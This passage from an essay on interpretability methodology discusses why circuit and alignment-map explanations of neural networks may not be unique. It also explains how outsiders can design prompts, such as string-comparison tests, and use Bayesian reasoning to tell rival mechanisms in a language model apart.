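Even then, the result depends on the direction of the test. Researchers can spoil one part of a normal run (noising) or repair one part of a spoiled run (denoising). In the example, spoiling A alone changes nothing, so noising finds neither A nor B. Repairing either one restores the answer, so denoising finds both. By contrast, when a circuit needs all of its parts, noising finds every part and denoising finds only the output, according to a 2024 paper by Heimersheim and Nanda cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The 2026 paper also cites evidence of redundant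 pathways in a real model, Meta's Llama-2 7B, where several circuits write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits in a language model can reproduce its behavior on a task while sharing few connections. Part of the argument is that a large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different subsets must add up to almost the same final result. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change the answer.

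*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in language models from three families answering ordinary questions, alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. The proof would suggest the opposite, but the two results need not conflict. The proof covers any subset of connections in the network, whereas the experiment tested only subsets of the group of neurons that a researcher would have reported.

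### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Interventions on A and B settled the matter because there was no doubt about what the nodes were. In a trained network, researchers have to find the variables with an alignment map, and the result depends on which maps they allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if they allow every map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

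1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

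A single layer and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, v, are enough to show the core of the proof. Each input x produces different activations, so a map can send them to a list of coordinates in which one holds v(x) and the rest identify x. Replacing v(x) with v(x′), the value from another input x′, leaves the coordinates that identify x unchanged. If v(x′) equals v(x), the whole list is unchanged and the network gives its usual correct answer. If they differ, the new list doesn't correspond to any real input, so the map can send it back to any unused activations. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network give the answer that the algorithm would give for x with v set to v(x′), and the map sends the list to those activations.

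The algorithm can be absurd. For example, it could record whether a city's name has an even number of letters, check that record against the name, and then give the state capital if the two agree and "Paris" if they don't. On ordinary prompts the two always agree, so the algorithm always gives the right capital. The theorem provides a map under which replacing the record in a run on Dallas, which has six letters, with the record from a run on Oakland, which has seven, makes the network answer "Paris".

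The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find maps by training them. They tested Pythia open language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing two-name sentences. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver in the second half of the sentence is the first or the second person named. With flexible nonlinear maps, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. The 100 percent score therefore can't reflect a mechanism in the untrained models for completing these sentences. The map, which is itself a neural network, must have supplied the missing computation.

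Sutter and colleagues also trained a small network to compare two pairs. Linear maps found the algorithm's variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. This difference, which researchers would normally take to show where the network does its comparisons, disappeared with nonlinear maps. For an algorithm that only copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with every map they used. They suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough.

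### Replies to the triviality problem

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem. They argued that if a physical object implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it holds even with a requirement of this kind.

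The most common response is to limit the maps, usually to linear ones such as rotations. This is partly justified because later layers can easily use information in linear form. But Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences represented the sequences nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues say nobody has yet shown a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own ability much more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did. They found this suggestive but said they couldn't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps, whose accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own.

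Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model to record the gender of a sentence's subject. Say this neuron, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. The model also has a direction, n, that controls whether the next verb is "is" (when n is negative) or "are" (when n is positive). "The man next to the counter" might have g = −1 and n = −0.5, and "The woman next to the counter" g = 1 and n = −0.5.

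A 45-degree rotation replaces g and n with coordinates proportional to g + n and g − n. In the man's sentence, g + n is −1.5 and g − n is −0.5. If a researcher swaps in the woman's value of g + n, which is 0.5, and undoes the rotation, g becomes 0 and n becomes 0.5, so the model writes "are". The opposite swap leaves the woman's sentence with "is". The subject's gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. The verb changes in the man's sentence because the swap turns a difference in g into a difference in n.

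Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found examples in pretrained models on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. They accept that a network may implement many algorithms in the minimal sense, but say that most of these explain very little. People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after more training. If we explain a child's correct judgments about pairs of shapes and faces with the pairwise algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down too, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. An explanation that depends on a contrived map gives no reason to expect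 this.

There is some evidence that the test works. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted a map using some people's names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables and found that these variables helped predict a model's behavior on new variants of a task. A variant might change the currency in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers. But the test doesn't exclude every contrived map. The nonlinear maps that fitted untrained Pythia models did well on new sentences, as long as the names in them had been used to fit the maps.

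A unique explanation may not always be needed. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may work equally well if the aim is to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model toward a certain answer, but less so for someone who relies on an explanation to rule something out, such as a second pathway that could produce the same behavior after the first is disabled. In the example with A and B, the circuit {A} predicts every normal output, but disabling A would not change the output.

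Some researchers have also looked for conditions under which an explanation is unique. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports experiments on small networks that compute logical functions. Training methods that encourage a network to use few connections were only weakly related to uniqueness, while wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had also found. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more and more redundant circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't be enough, since in their experiments this never narrowed the candidates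 to one.

### Whether two networks share an interpretation

Researchers can also test whether two networks work the same way without first specifying how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they create variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's.

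In each round, network 1 scores a point if its activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of network 2, and network 2 is scored in the same way. If the networks share an interpretation, each should score about half the time, giving about one point per round. If they don't, each should resemble its own variant more, giving two points per round. Sun and Toneva define *congruity* as 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the total number of points and n the number of rounds. Congruity should be close to 1 if the networks share an interpretation and close to 0 if they don't.

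They checked the measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also partly reflected how different the algorithms were.

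Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the two-name sentences. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

If a developer showed that a closed model was congruent with a small open one on some task, outsiders could study the open model instead. But computing congruity requires the activations of both networks, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's measurement. It also requires a circuit for each network, to determine which parts can be altered safely, and researchers may not be able to identify that circuit uniquely.

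### What prompts add to a developer's interventions

A prompt is an intervention on the input, and it changes everything that depends on the input. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the city, the state and the capital. A prompt that begins "Suppose Dallas were in California" doesn't isolate the state either, because it gives the network more text to process and doesn't determine what happens to the internal variable. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's account of the interventions that would distinguish the pairwise circuit from the copying one.

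People who see only a network's outputs can still check part of the matching condition. An algorithm that describes a network has to predict its output when nobody intervenes on it, so a single wrong prediction counts against the claim, given the usual auxiliary assumptions. The imaginary gender rule fails this test. It predicts that "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are", but the model writes "is". That output could refute the rule, even though swaps inside the network seemed to support it.

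An outsider can also prompt the model with inputs the developer didn't test. If the developer found a circuit using one set of names, the outsider can't repeat the swaps with new names but can check whether the algorithm still predicts the model's answers. They can try other forms of the task too, which matters because Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails to transfer to another. A wrong prediction would show that the algorithm is too narrow or that the model handles the new inputs differently. Correct predictions would support only the claim that the model computes the same function as the algorithm on the new inputs.

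The value of the developer's own evidence depends on details that only the developer can provide, such as what kind of alignment map they used, whether they fitted and tested it on different inputs, and which other algorithms they tried. If they trained the map, outsiders should also want to know how well the same procedure scores on a copy of the model with random weights, since 100 percent means little if an untrained model reaches it too. Lindsey and colleagues' Texas experiment is less exposed to this problem because they trained their stand-in model to reproduce Claude's computations in general, not to make a two-step algorithm pass a test. But the experiment doesn't rule out that another account would pass as well.

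Outsiders can also influence which interventions a developer runs. Suppose someone finds a city for which Claude names the wrong state capital, even though it names the right state when asked only for that. They can't tell whether the model failed to find the state on the original prompt or found it and then failed to use it. The developer can find out by setting the model's internal representation of the state on that prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

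## Output predictions that separate rival mechanisms

Outsiders can't change a closed model's activations, but they can choose its prompts. A few well-chosen prompts can rule out a rival mechanism that hundreds of ordinary ones would not. The tester needs a discriminating prediction, which is a prediction of an output that the claimed mechanism would produce and a named rival would not.

To find prompts that separate rival mechanisms, the tester first writes down the claimed mechanism in enough detail to predict its answer to any prompt. They then list rivals that would also explain the outputs so far, predict each rival's answers to many possible prompts, and send the prompts on which the predictions differ most. They should finish the list and the predictions before seeing any results. Under the "differential verdict rule" in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers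 decide in advance which result would support each hypothesis and which would count against it. Without such a rule, researchers can count the same positive result as support for several hypotheses.

### Comparing two strings

Suppose a model reads two four-letter strings, written with the letters A to J, and answers "same" or "different". The developer claims that the model compares the strings position by position. One rival mechanism compares how often each letter occurs in each string and ignores the order, so it would answer "same" for BDGH and HGDB.

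A test on random pairs would probably miss the difference. If the first string has four different letters, as BDGH does, only 23 of the other 9,999 possible strings are rearrangements of it. On every other pair both mechanisms answer "different". If the tester picks the second string at random, the chance that 100 pairs include no rearrangement is (1 − 23/9,999)¹⁰⁰, or about 79 percent. The tester would need about 1,300 random pairs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The tester wouldn't learn much from the score either, since a model that compared letter counts would be right on 99.8 percent of such pairs.

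A tester who has thought of the rival can send a rearranged pair, and the two mechanisms then give opposite answers. The same goes for other rivals, such as checking only the first and last letters. This table lists each mechanism's answers when the first string is BDGH.

| Second string | Every position | Letter counts | First and last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDGH | same | same | same |
| FACJ | different | different | different |
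| HGDB | different | same | different |
| BGDH | different | same | same |
| BAGH | different | different | same |

The first two rows do not distinguish the mechanisms. The next two are enough to identify any of the three, because each mechanism gives a different pair of answers to HGDB and BGDH.

If the model answers "different" to both, that rules out the letter-count and end-letter mechanisms but leaves at least three others. The model could compare the strings position by position, start with the last letters and work backwards, or read each string as a four-digit number, with A as 0 and J as 9, and compare 1367 with 1637. These three mechanisms give the same answer on every pair, so the model's answers cannot separate them. The result supports only the claim that the model's answer depends on which letter is in which place. It does not support the claim that the model goes through the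 positions one at a time, or in any particular order.

### What each kind of output evidence can exclude

Correct answers rule out only the mechanisms that would have got them wrong, and on random string pairs that is hardly any. Errors are often more informative because equally accurate mechanisms can fail on different inputs. Vision researchers compare systems' errors using a measure called error consistency. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) describes it as capturing which individual images people and networks find easy or difficult. Some agreement is expected from accuracy alone. If two systems are each right on 90 percent of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so only agreement above 82 percent suggests that they find the same images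 hard.

When people and models make the same errors, the cause may be hard questions more than a shared mechanism. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight open models items from a set of 160 short stories, each with two possible explanations of what had happened. People chose the right explanation 82.5 percent of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 percent of the time on items it got wrong. This doesn't show that R1 and human brains work alike. Arthur does use the models' errors as evidence against simple memorization, arguing that models that had seen the items in training should have scored almost perfectly. That prediction helps separate memorization from other mechanisms, though it assumes that memorization would have been nearly complete.

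Output probabilities can separate mechanisms that give identical answers, as the logits did for the Clock and Pizza networks. In the string example, a model that compares the strings as numbers might compare them only approximately. It would then be less sure that BDGH differs from BDGI (1367 and 1368) than that BDGH differs from CDGH (1367 and 2367). The position-by-position account gives no reason to expect that difference. However, predicting a probability requires an extra assumption about how the mechanism's internal steps affect the model's confidence, and a defender of the proposed mechanism can revise that assumption if the prediction fails.

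Paired inputs let the tester change one thing at a time. BGDH and BAGH both keep the end letters of BDGH, but BGDH only reorders the letters, while BAGH replaces one. If a model judges BGDH to be the same as BDGH and BAGH to be different, it is probably ignoring letter order rather than the middle of the string. Pairs also guard against explanations unrelated to the mechanism. A model that always answered "different" would pass any test made up only of rearranged strings, so the tester has to include some identical pairs. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* similarly requires a matched control for every targeted change, because otherwise a skeptic can attribute the effect to something that changed along with it.

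Testing new forms of a task mainly rules out mechanisms that work only on the old forms. For example, a model that handles both four-letter and five-letter strings can't be relying only on a table of answers for four-letter strings. Failure on the longer strings is harder to interpret, because a model that compares four-letter strings by position might use another method for longer ones. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that circuits often don't transfer between variants of a task.

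Interference between tasks can show whether a model keeps them separate. Suppose a prompt asks whether BDGH matches BDGA and whether CEFA matches CEFH. Both pairs differ in the last letter, but BDGH and CEFA together contain the same eight letters as BDGA and CEFH, so a model that pooled letter counts across both problems would find no difference. If the model gets each problem right alone but calls both pairs "same" when they appear together, pooling is a good explanation. To check that the longer prompt isn't the cause, the tester can replace the second problem with CEFI and CEFJ, where pooling would not hide the difference. Interference on both versions would suggest only that the model does worse with two problems at once.

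As with the Dallas prompt, response time reveals little about the mechanism, because a transformer runs the same layers for each token. Response time mostly depends on how much text the model writes. According to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), a language model's response time is almost proportional to its number of tokens.

The length of a model's written reasoning can be more useful if the model carries out the procedure in writing. To find the greatest common divisor of 610 and 377, for example, testing every possible divisor from 377 down would take far more tokens than Euclid's method. But the token counts that outsiders see may be coarse. In *Think Fast* (2026), the reasoning-token counts of OpenAI's o3-mini came only in multiples of 64.

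Several researchers have compared these counts with human thinking time. In 2025 a team led by Evelina Fedorenko at MIT found that the problems that require the most processing from reasoning models also take people the longest, as MIT News reported. Arthur found the same tendency on the story items, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models after controlling for question length. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also had a significant correlation of 0.20. Arthur treats the match as an empirical regularity and does not claim that people and models share an algorithm. This caution seems right, because most mechanisms would need more steps for harder problems.

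### Images designed to make models disagree

Vision researchers try to find which neural network best describes how people recognize objects. Networks trained on the same kind of images mostly agree with one another and with people on new images of that kind, so such images hardly separate them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made images on which the networks disagreed and then asked people what they saw.

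To make one of these images, they chose two networks, A and B, and two categories, such as the digits 7 and 3. They gave every possible image x a score:

c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

Here p_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to the image containing a 7, and the other terms are defined similarly. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only if A assigns a high probability to a 7 and a low probability to a 3, while B does the opposite. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score, aiming for a score of at least 0.75. People's judgments of such an image can't agree with both networks.

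The first experiment compared nine networks that recognize handwritten digits. Thirty people looked at 720 of these images, 20 for each pair of networks, and at 100 ordinary test images, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. A generative network predicted their ratings best. Such a network learns what images of each digit look like and then finds which digit best accounts for a given image. Most of the other networks were discriminative, which means they learn only to assign labels to images. On the ordinary images alone, however, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than the generative one did.

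A second experiment compared 60 people with seven networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Each person rated 420 synthetic images and 60 ordinary ones. The network that best predicted their ratings was trained both to label images and to model what they look like. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did. Golan and colleagues concluded that none of their networks fully explained human judgments, although the tests had ranked the networks.

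Some pairs of discriminative networks produced images that looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. The method is useful in such cases because a test that only picked the better network would have hidden that neither was right.

An outsider could adapt the method to study a closed language model, with the model taking the place of the human participants. The rivals would be small programs or networks that each carry out one candidate mechanism. With complete access to these rivals, the outsider can search for prompts on which their outputs differ and use the closed model's API only for the final test. The difficult part is building a rival that behaves like a language model on ordinary prompts.

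In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to large image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Some earlier evidence suggested that this training makes networks' vision more like people's. To keep the images recognizable, they searched over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels. Their search method tries batches of candidates and needs only the classifiers' output probabilities, so it would also work through an API that returns them.

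They made 1,008 images. For each one, two of four classifiers chose different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. The classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other people who saw an image matched an individual's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous.

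The experiment could have shown that one classifier matched people much better than its rival. In each pair, every human choice had to match one of the two classifiers, so their scores added up to 100 percent. If one had described human categories accurately, it would have scored about 86 percent and the other about 14, which Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated participants. The real scores stayed between 42.1 and 57.9 percent, so neither classifier in any pair described the human choices well. When the researchers took confidence into account, two of the four classifiers showed a weak match with people that the simple comparison had missed.

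Each classifier also matched people more often, 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time, on images designed to separate the other three. Part of the failure therefore came from peculiarities of individual classifiers that only a test aimed at them would expose. If an outsider designs prompts to separate two rival mechanisms, those prompts may be a weak test of a third.

Other studies have also found that designed inputs can separate models better than ordinary ones. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), six models made overlapping predictions about how alike randomly chosen faces would look, but sets of faces optimized to make the models disagree separated each model from all the others. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves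 DNN prediction accuracy*, made sounds for which two models predicted different brain responses. One model's predictions were substantially more accurate in every region of the auditory cortex they tested, an advantage that did not appear at all with natural sounds. That study measured brain activity, not behavior, but it used designed inputs for the same reason.

Disagreement between models doesn't by itself separate rival mechanisms. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) collected 43,960 scenarios on which 12 leading language models strongly disagreed. The scenarios reveal differences in the values the models express and gaps in the developers' written rules. They don't discriminate between mechanisms, because nobody used competing accounts of how the models work to predict the answers.

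### Measuring how much a prompt would tell

Expected information gain makes "where the rivals differ most" precise. It is the amount, in bits, by which the tester expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty about which mechanism is right. Suppose the tester considers the position-by-position and letter-count mechanisms equally likely. The answer to a rearranged pair shows which one is right, so it gives 1 bit. A random pair gives 1 bit in the rare case that it is a rearrangement and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is about 0.0023 bits. If the model gives a different answer from its mechanism's 10 percent of the time, the expected gain from a rearranged pair is still about 0.53 bits.

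Golan and colleagues described this as the ideal way to choose images but found it hard to carry out for large vision networks, so they used their simpler score. It is feasible for smaller models. In *auto-psych* (2026), AI agents run psychology experiments from start to finish. A design agent proposes pairs of stimuli, a program computes each theory's predictions and scores the pairs by expected information gain, and the agent keeps about 32. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar method for systems that change over time, searching for the input signal that makes the outputs of two candidate models differ most.

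*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, a system that proposes experiments to distinguish competing theories of how people choose between two products. Each theory is a computer program, and all of them use the same rule for turning preferences into choices, including a rate of random answers, so they can differ only in the mechanism that produces the preferences. Outsiders testing a language model could also apply one rule for how often the model errs to every proposed mechanism, so that no one could defend a favored explanation by assuming more errors.

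Rival models are much harder to tell apart when each is fitted flexibly to the data. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) took 20 vision networks and reweighted each one's internal features to fit 4.5 million human judgments about which of three images is the odd one out. They then used each fitted network in turn to simulate human answers, and refitted the feature weightings of all 20 to those answers from scratch. Even with millions of simulated judgments, the network that had generated the answers predicted them best less than 80 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 5 percent of the time, so the data were informative, but the flexible fitting let some networks imitate others. Anderson's mimicry argument describes the extreme case, in which any adjustment is allowed. The image triplets were also random, and triplets chosen to separate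 the fitted networks might have identified the right one more often.

There is some evidence that designing good experiments is a separate skill from stating predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested nine language models on planning experiments to identify an unknown system. Models that designed more discriminating experiments identified the system more often, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation between identifying the system and skill at stating predictions was 0.59, which was not clearly different from zero. Prompting the models to state predictions more explicitly improved the predictions but did not clearly improve accuracy at identifying the system. With only nine models, the correlations could partly reflect some models being better at everything. Still, they fit the string example, where a tester can state correct predictions for 100 random pairs and learn nothing.

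### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found two learned algorithms that a tester can distinguish by their outputs. They trained language models to track objects through a series of rearrangements and give the current order after each one. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120. The training data came from a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, and most of the models were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters.

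The models learned one of two algorithms. The first, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm, combines rearrangements in groups. One layer combines neighboring pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so seven layers can cover 100 rearrangements. The second, the parity-associative algorithm, computes in its early layers whether the whole sequence is even or odd, then finds the rest of the answer by combining groups. A rearrangement is even or odd according to the number of two-object swaps it takes, and a sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd rearrangements, so this first step is the parity problem for strings of bits again. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible orders to three.

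Some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different algorithms. Both kinds of model answered almost perfectly on sequences up to about the length of the training sequences, so tests at those lengths would not have separated them. Beyond a certain length, accuracy dropped steeply. To examine these failures, Li, Guo and Andreas recorded how often a model gave exactly the right order at each length and how often it gave an order with the right parity. They then found the length at which each kind of accuracy fell below 98 percent.

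Models with the associative algorithm lost track of the order and its parity at the same sequence length, because they don't calculate parity separately. Models with the parity-associative algorithm kept getting the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. With three objects, two of the five wrong orders have the same parity as the right one. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong orders, roughly 40 percent would have the right parity. If its parity calculation worked and its second step failed, nearly all of them would. Anyone who can send the model long sequences and read its answers can check this.

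The researchers also trained small classifiers to read the order and its parity from the activations, and replaced activations from one sequence with those from another. The two methods always sorted the models the same way. In the parity-associative models, parity became readable in the early layers, and some attention heads attended almost entirely to odd rearrangements. For later experiments, the researchers sorted models by their accuracy curves alone, after 10,000 training steps. They had learned what the curves meant from internal evidence, so someone who sees only a new model's outputs would have to trust that the same link between curve and mechanism holds.

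The type of model mattered more than its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the other if they started from random weights. Some models fitted neither pattern. Li, Guo and Andreas warn that an algorithm's signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses it. If a model still gets parity right on sequences too long for it to get the order right, it must handle parity at least partly separately, but the curves don't show which layers do this or how the model computes the rest. Even the activations left the rest of the computation unclear, because different training runs seemed to represent it in different ways.

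### Unlisted rivals, noise and changed models

A discriminating test can compare only the mechanisms the tester has listed. Li, Guo and Andreas took three candidate algorithms from earlier work, in which a model follows the rearrangements one by one, all at once, or in growing groups. They added the parity-associative algorithm, which they had not seen proposed before, and many of their models turned out to use it. A test of only the published candidates would have left it out.

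The choice of test inputs can also hide an unlisted rival. Suppose the string model classifies both HGDB and BGDH as matching BDGH, and the tester concludes that it compares letter counts. It might instead check only which letters occur, not how often. When the first string has four different letters, the two mechanisms always give the same output, because a four-letter string can contain all four only by using each once. Comparing AABC with ABBC would separate them, but only someone who had thought of the second mechanism would have a reason to try it.

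Sometimes the results show that the list of rival mechanisms is incomplete. If the model calls HGDB the same and BGDH different, none of the three mechanisms in the table is right. The model may treat a string and its reversal as equal. When two rivals disagree on a single yes-or-no question, the answer always matches one of them, so tests with many possible outcomes are more likely to expose a missing mechanism. Outsiders should therefore keep results that fit none of the rivals rather than assign them to the closest one.

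Sampling noise is easier to deal with. If 90 percent of a model's replies match the answer its mechanism implies, a single reply will mislead the tester one time in ten, but the majority of five independent replies will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. It is better to spread the replies over several rearranged pairs, because repeating one prompt does not show how the model treats the others. Finer measurements need more repetition. When Arthur ran three reasoning models with random sampling, the correlation between reasoning length and human response time took between 8 and 19 runs of every item to settle.

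A tester who searches many prompts for surprising answers will find some by luck. If 100 prompts have no real effect and the tester accepts any result that would arise by luck less than 5 percent of the time, about five will appear to work. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that guards against this when researchers compare two versions of a model. They use one set of responses to propose differences and a separate set to test them, and they correct for the number of differences proposed. Someone who sees only a model's outputs can likewise use one set of replies to choose prompts that separate rival mechanisms, then draw conclusions only from new replies to those prompts.

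The model behind an API may also change or disappear. Arthur wanted to repeat an earlier study with the same models but had to replace QwQ-32B because it was no longer available. A silent change is worse, because the tester may attribute answers from two models to one mechanism. If the tester sends the rearranged strings in March and the single-letter changes in June, and the provider updates the model in between, the combined answers could match a mechanism that neither version uses. Testers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version where the provider offers one, mixing the different kinds of prompt in random order, and sending the same control prompts at the beginning and end. If the answers to the controls shift by more than sampling noise explains, the tester has to start again. The model may still have changed on other prompts even if the control answers stay stable.

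## How much a passed test should raise confidence in a mechanism

A model that calls HGDB different from BDGH gives the answer that position-by-position comparison predicts. How far this should raise a tester's confidence depends on how often a model with another mechanism would give the same answer. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, expresses this as a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

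The prior odds are how many times more probable the tester considers one mechanism than another before the test, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the model's answer under the first mechanism divided by its probability under the second.

In the string example, suppose the model compares either every position or only the letter counts, and that under either mechanism it gives the opposite of the implied answer 5 percent of the time. For a random pair of strings that are not rearrangements of each other, both mechanisms imply "different". The model gives that answer with probability 0.95 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and the odds between the mechanisms don't change. The answer "same" doesn't change them either, because its ratio is 0.05/0.05 = 1.

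On a rearranged pair, position comparison implies "different" and letter counting implies "same". If the model answers "different", the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favor of position comparison. A tester who began with even odds should now be 95 percent confident in position comparison. One who began at 4 to 1 against it should now be 83 percent confident, since the odds become 19 to 4 in favor. An answer of "same" has a ratio of 1/19, so it cancels one answer of "different".

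Forward comparison, the claimed mechanism, gives the same answer to every pair as backward comparison, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. A tester who thought forward comparison twice as likely as backward comparison will still think so after a million pairs.

The figure of 19 depends on the slip rate. It would be 99 if the model slipped 1 percent of the time and 4 if it slipped 20 percent of the time. A tester can estimate the slip rate from the model's errors on random pairs, because both mechanisms give the same answers on those pairs. The tester then has to assume that the model slips equally often on rearranged pairs, even though those pairs may be harder.

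Prior odds can come from research on other models. In experiments by Li, Guo and Andreas, GPT-2 models split about evenly between two algorithms for tracking permutations, so someone testing another GPT-2 model trained the same way could reasonably start from even odds. For a closed model with an undisclosed architecture and training recipe, the prior odds are closer to a guess.

### Repeated prompts that share a weakness

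If slips are independent, the ratios multiply. Two rearranged pairs give 19 × 19 = 361, and ten give about 6 trillion. Ten short prompts don't justify that much confidence, because the slips aren't independent.

A model that counts letters might miscount strings that are split into unfamiliar tokens, as reversed strings might often be. It would then answer "different" to nearly all reversed strings without comparing positions. Suppose half of the 5 percent slip rate comes from a fault that affects every reversed string alike, and the other half from errors that occur independently on each prompt. Two correct answers then give a ratio of about 36 instead of 361, and no number of reversed strings can raise the ratio above 39. If the whole slip rate came from the shared fault, a thousand reversed strings would give the same ratio as one.

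Passing several tests should raise confidence more when the prompts are unlikely to share a fault. For example, a tester could combine a reversed string, a string with only its middle letters exchanged, and a longer string with two letters swapped.

### Mechanisms that nobody has listed

A likelihood ratio compares two mechanisms but doesn't show whether either is right. To estimate how probable position comparison is overall, the tester also has to allow for mechanisms nobody has thought of. Suppose they assign a probability of 45 percent to position comparison, 45 percent to letter counts and 10 percent to "some other mechanism", with the same slip rate throughout. The model then answers "different" to a rearranged pair.

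Position comparison gives this answer with probability 0.95, and letter counting gives it with probability 0.05. "Some other mechanism" has no definite probability of giving it, because it is a mixture of unknown mechanisms in unknown proportions. If all of them imply "different", the probability of position comparison rises to 78 percent. If all of them imply "same", it rises to 94 percent. After many more such answers, it approaches 100 percent in the "same" case but never passes 82 percent in the "different" case, because there the tester has ruled out only letter counting.

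Pierre Duhem argued that even if an experiment refuted the theory that light consists of particles, it would not prove the wave theory, since light might be something else. The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this into an argument from history, which he describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Aristotelian mechanics gave way to Cartesian, then Newtonian, then today's mechanics. Each time, the evidence for the older theory also supported a successor that nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that our present theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

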